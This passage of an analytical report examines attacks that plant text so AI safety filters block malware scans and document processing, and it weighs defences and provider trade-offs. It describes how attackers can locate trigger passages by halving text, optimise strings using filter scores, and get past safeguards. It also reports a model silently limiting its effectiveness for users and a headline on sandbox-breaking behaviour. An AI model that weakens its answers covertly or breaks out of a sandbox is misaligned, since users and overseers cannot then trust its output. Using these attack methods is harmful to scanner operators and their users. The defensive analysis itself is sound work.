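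### Which measures have evidence behind them

JFrog, Zscaler and ESET advise companies that scan for malware, so they concentrate on keeping unassessed files out. Frichette advises anyone who runs an application on Claude and gives more attention to restoring service. Frichette also recommends filtering out the planted test string, while Cohen considers an attempt to manipulate the scanner a warning sign about the file. An application can do what both suggest by replacing the planted text and keeping a record of it.

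| Measure | Recommended by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up a missing verdict with another check | Cohen, Zscaler, ESET, Frichette | Follows from how fail-open code works; no measured results |
| Separate documents from instructions | Cohen, Zscaler | No test against blocks by a separate filter |
| Keep checks that don't use a model | Cohen, ESET | Such checks detected the Hades packages |
| Use more than one model | ESET | Cohen's test of one file on several set-ups |
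| Remove flagged turns from the history | Frichette | Anthropic documents that blocks continue otherwise |
| Filter out known test strings | Frichette | The Wikipedia agent apparently recovered after its operator did this |
| Alert on a rise in blocks | Frichette | No measured results |
| Wait before using new package releases | Zscaler | PyPI quarantined six Hades packages within 30 minutes |

Waiting before using new releases would have protected companies from those six packages even if their scanners had failed open. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone approves an exception.

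Researchers have mostly tested ways to make planted text less effective, with poor results. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried randomly changing the input and adding protective text to counter the attack. Both methods made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. At a 10% false-positive rate, over 98% of the insurer's forty-document calls would fail even without an attacker.

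Rewording the user's question did little to counter the forbidden requests that Suo and colleagues planted. Filters for unnatural text are more promising against some attacks, because Shafran and colleagues found their own optimised documents easy to detect.

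## What providers can change, and what it costs

A developer can limit the damage from a block, but only the provider can change which text the filter checks, what happens when it flags something, and how much information it returns afterwards. The same filter also screens requests from people who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and most changes that would help the insurer would also help some of those people.

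### Passing the request to a weaker model

A provider can let a less capable model answer a flagged request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its apps used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). A weaker model can still explain a toxicology report to a claims handler, but it gives less help to someone making weapons.

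The current model, Fable 5.2, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers those about biology, chemistry and AI development. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

On the API, developers have to switch the fallback on. The simplest setting, which is still in beta, lets Anthropic choose the second model based on the category of the block. It doesn't work for batches. If the insurer added it to its overnight batch, each item would return an error, so the insurer has to collect the blocked items and resubmit them itself. If a block interrupts a streamed reply, the second model continues from the text already written. A five-line summary could have two lines from Fable and three from Opus, with a marker in the response where Opus takes over.

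Switching models helps most with borderline text, such as a page from a biology textbook. It helps less with a plain request for a weapon, because the Opus models have their own filters. Cohen's malware file, which opened with weapons-related text, stopped Claude in every setup Cohen tried.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company too switched models, rerouting high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, an older coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. It rerouted whole accounts at first and planned to judge most requests individually later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ChatGPT and Codex may instead ask the user to review a flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that this could happen to long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

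The Gemini API returns an error, and in its sample message Google asks the developer to modify the input and retry. This is reasonable advice for someone who wrote the input, but the insurer can't rewrite an invoice it received from a garage.

### A downgrade that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also restricted some requests without notifying users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, a document about its safety tests, which disclosed that Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" when a request concerned the development of the most advanced language models. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this as a silent switch to a less capable model. Either way, users would have taken the answer for Fable's best effort.

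Critics objected to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that a lab with the leading model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to stop hiding it. It apologised and began passing these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. It said it had hidden the restriction because a visible safeguard must be robust against people probing it, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

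Hiding a downgrade does make it harder for an attacker to tell which wording worked, but it is worse than a block for anyone building an application. A program can detect a block by checking the stop reason, whereas a weakened answer looks like a normal one. If a malware scanner received a clean verdict from a weakened model, its operator would have no reason to run a second check. In principle, a planted passage about AI chips could have lowered the quality of other people's answers without leaving a trace.

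Even a visible switch between models is easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had completed.

### Showing which text caused the block

If Anthropic's response identified the flagged passage, the insurer could quarantine the right document without searching through forty. A clerk could also see that the passage was an ordinary quotation from a doctor's letter and report the false positive.

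An attacker with an account could use the same information. They could submit a text, learn which words caused the block, and then reword a dangerous request to avoid those words or plant them in other people's files.

Withholding the location gives only modest protection, though. If one short passage causes the block by itself, an attacker can find it by repeatedly halving the text, as the insurer does with its documents. A text of 1,000 words takes about ten tests. Withholding the location still has some value, because each flagged test may count against the attacker's account.

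A numerical score would reveal more than a location. In the queries-only attack in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, the search program could only count how many test prompts a candidate string blocked. A score would also show whether each small edit moved the text closer to the threshold, which would make the search much easier.

A provider could compromise by identifying which document or conversation turn triggered the block, but not which words. That would be enough for the insurer to quarantine a file.

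General advice involves the same trade-off. For a 2025 model, Anthropic listed harmless kinds of text that tended to set off its filters, so that developers could avoid them. Anyone who wanted to cause a block could read the list too. Google, by contrast, can give "OTHER" as the reason for blocking a prompt, which helps neither an attacker nor the developer who has to fix the problem.

### Judging documents separately from the request

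The provider could judge the clerk's question and each document separately. If the filter flagged only one of forty documents, the provider could leave it out, answer from the others and report the omission. The insurer would get its 39 summaries without having to search for the flagged document. But it would have to read the report of the omission, because a question about a whole claim could get a confident answer even if the omitted document was the one letter disputing the injury.

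If the filter treated files more leniently than typed messages, people could move harmful requests into documents. Checking files and messages separately would also miss harmful combinations, such as the pesticide's safety sheet and the question about a lethal dose.

A careful provider would therefore still check everything together, so the filter would read each document twice, roughly doubling its work. The current rule would also have to be replaced with one that decides whether the user wants the model to carry out a request found in a document or only describe it. A reasoning filter might be able to do this, but it would be slower and easier to stall.

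Lenient treatment is safer when the model ignores instructions in documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps when a stranger wrote the dangerous request without the user's knowledge, but not when the user is the attacker and tells the model to follow the file.

Providers can also rely more on checking the reply. This check could allow a harmless reply that calls a file malicious, even if the file contains a request for a bomb, and still block bomb instructions wherever the question came from. However, the provider would pay to generate text it may throw away, and a user might ask the model to disguise a harmful answer. Checking late also isn't enough by itself. Cohen saw filters replace replies that had already begun to identify the malware, probably because the filters were still reacting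 to the text in the file.

### Returning a warning with the answer

In an annotation-only mode, the filter labels the text but doesn't stop the request. Google's older Gemini interface is a partial example because it returned safety ratings with its replies and let developers choose the blocking threshold. An insurer could ignore a violence rating on an accident report but hold a letter rated as harassment. Planted text would produce a label instead of a missing answer, and a malware scanner could treat the label as evidence.

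This only works if the developer heeds the warnings, and a malicious developer would ignore them. That risk is reasonable for providers to take with rude language but hard to justify with weapons. Google lets developers turn off its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but not its core protections. Annotation would therefore prevent many of the insurer's accidental blocks, but an attacker could still cause a block by choosing a subject that the provider always blocks.

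### Making filters harder to trigger on purpose

Zhang, Xiong and Mao borrowed their two defences, random changes and protective text, from research on jailbreaks. Random changes may help because a string found by a search program can stop working if a few characters change. A program optimises the protective text to counteract the attacker's text.

The researchers tried both against a strong version of the attack, in which the attacker had full access to the filter and put the string at the end. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* reports that the attack's success rate fell from above 96% "to at least 40%". That wording leaves unclear whether 40% was the best result or the worst.

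The defense made the filter less accurate even when no attack was under way. The filter detected less than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would catch fewer than 30 of them and block more than 990 harmless requests, so over 97% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

Random changes probably damage the clues in a harmful request along with the planted string. But the researchers tested two borrowed methods on open models, so their result doesn't prove that every defence must have this drawback. Neither method helps against the plainer attacks. The comment in the Hades packages would still be a recognisable request for weapons after a few random changes, and a filter that missed it would miss real requests too.

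Newer filters have not clearly solved the problem. When Shi and colleagues attacked four filters for images and text in 2026, the filter that reasons before deciding did only slightly better than Llama Guard 3 Vision.

Providers have made more progress with accidental false positives. For its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted outside experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5.2 improved on this in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned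 cybersecurity.

Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, meaning as hard to get past. The 55% figure describes ordinary use, but an attacker can look for text that still triggers the filter, so a filter with half as many accidental blocks may be just as easy to trigger on purpose. To measure that, a provider would have to add text meant to trigger the filter to harmless requests and count how many are blocked. It would also have to report how many harmful requests the filter caught, since a filter that blocks nothing would score perfectly on the first test.

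### Different rules for different customers

A provider can also set stricter filters for some customers than for others. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If an account has recently sent GPT-5.6 many requests about cybersecurity or biology that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. Further risky requests can prolong these checks.

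Treating some users more strictly lets OpenAI be more lenient with everyone else, but planted text could put an innocent user in the stricter group. For example, a clerk who has opened flagged invoices for a week might find that even routine letters take longer.

Approved access instead relaxes the filters for customers the provider has vetted. For example, Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

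The cybersecurity programme has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for the first, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in the third. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. By default, customers must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Those with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, which are easy to steal. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

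Approval covers a company's work on its own code, products and infrastructure. Work for customers needs separate approval, which was not available for every kind of customer work in October 2026.

| Use of the model | Status |
|---|---|
| The company's staff protect its own systems | Open |
| The company's staff do security work for a customer, who receives only finished results | Open, with an application for each service |
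| Customers use a scanner or similar product but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Companies can only register interest |
| Customers can instruct the model or see its raw output | Companies can only register interest |

A company that sells an AI malware scanner therefore can't yet build it on approved access, although such scanners are an obvious target for planted text. Anthropic's own code-scanning service, Claude Security, is an exception. Pogorelec notes that enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the programme.

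Approved access may not stop the Hades trick. Under the plans Anthropic described in June, cybersecurity customers would get a model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and biology customers would get one that still had them. If the current programmes keep that separation, a comment about biological weapons could still block a scan by a security team approved to study malware. The malware's author can write the comment about any subject for which security companies have no exemption.

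Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI approves a specific person or service, project, model and product. A customer approved for the level called Daybreak Blue has to apply again to use the specialist models in Daybreak Red. These limits reduce the damage from a stolen login. They are especially important because an approved agent has fewer safeguards when it reads strangers' files, which might contain instructions for it.

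### Are strict filters to blame?

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers will exploit. The technical analysis that Schneier quoted places more blame on the software around the model. It describes the Hades comment as a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems", which use a language model as their first step.

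The case for strict filters is that models have become more capable and bad intentions are hard to recognise. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Legitimate research can look very similar to weapons work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks only obvious cases will miss attackers who carefully describe dangerous work as ordinary research.

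Good recent evidence supports keeping a separate filter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models tested this way had refused. OpenAI corrected the problem after SecureBio reported it. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers appear to have compensated for a fault in the model's training. Axios also reported that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched them off for testing at the time.

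These cases support having a filter, but they are weaker evidence for how wide its safety margin should be. Suppose blocking a harmless request costs $1 and a successful attack would cost $100 billion. A block is then worthwhile if the request has more than a one in 100 billion chance of leading to the attack. Nobody can estimate such a small probability, and the same reasoning could justify blocking almost anything. The $1 figure also depends on a mistaken block doing no more than annoying someone. Mistakenly blocking a malware scan could let a worm into a company.

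A wide margin doesn't guarantee security either. Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before Fable 5's launch looking for a universal way around its filters and found none. But the reported workaround that led to the model's suspension emerged within three days of launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the replacement classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases.

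Scott-Railton is right that the blind spot exists, since planted text stopped several common set-ups in Cohen's test. A less aggressive filter wouldn't remove it, because the Hades comment contained a request for biological and nuclear weapons, which even the narrowest filter should catch. The filter fails there because it treats a request in text submitted for analysis as if the user had made it.

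A filter's strictness matters more when the attacker wants to avoid notice. If a broad biology filter blocks an ordinary textbook page, the attacker can plant that page in a file, and nobody reviewing the file will find the page suspicious. A narrower filter forces the attacker to plant something more alarming, which ordinary software can search for.

A scanner that holds every file that lacks a verdict defeats the Hades trick, whatever the provider does. Providers share some responsibility for how often developers fail to hold these files, because several providers report a block as a successful response. A developer who pastes a suspicious package into a chatbot has no pipeline in which to make this fix.

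Careful code can't give the insurer its answer either. A program that holds a blocked letter for a clerk avoids a wrong payment, but the customer still has to wait. The insurer needs the provider to block fewer harmless documents and to identify any it does block.

ChatGPT's success with Cohen's file suggests that a provider can filter requests without stopping malware analysis, but that was one file in June 2026, before OpenAI introduced the stricter safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.
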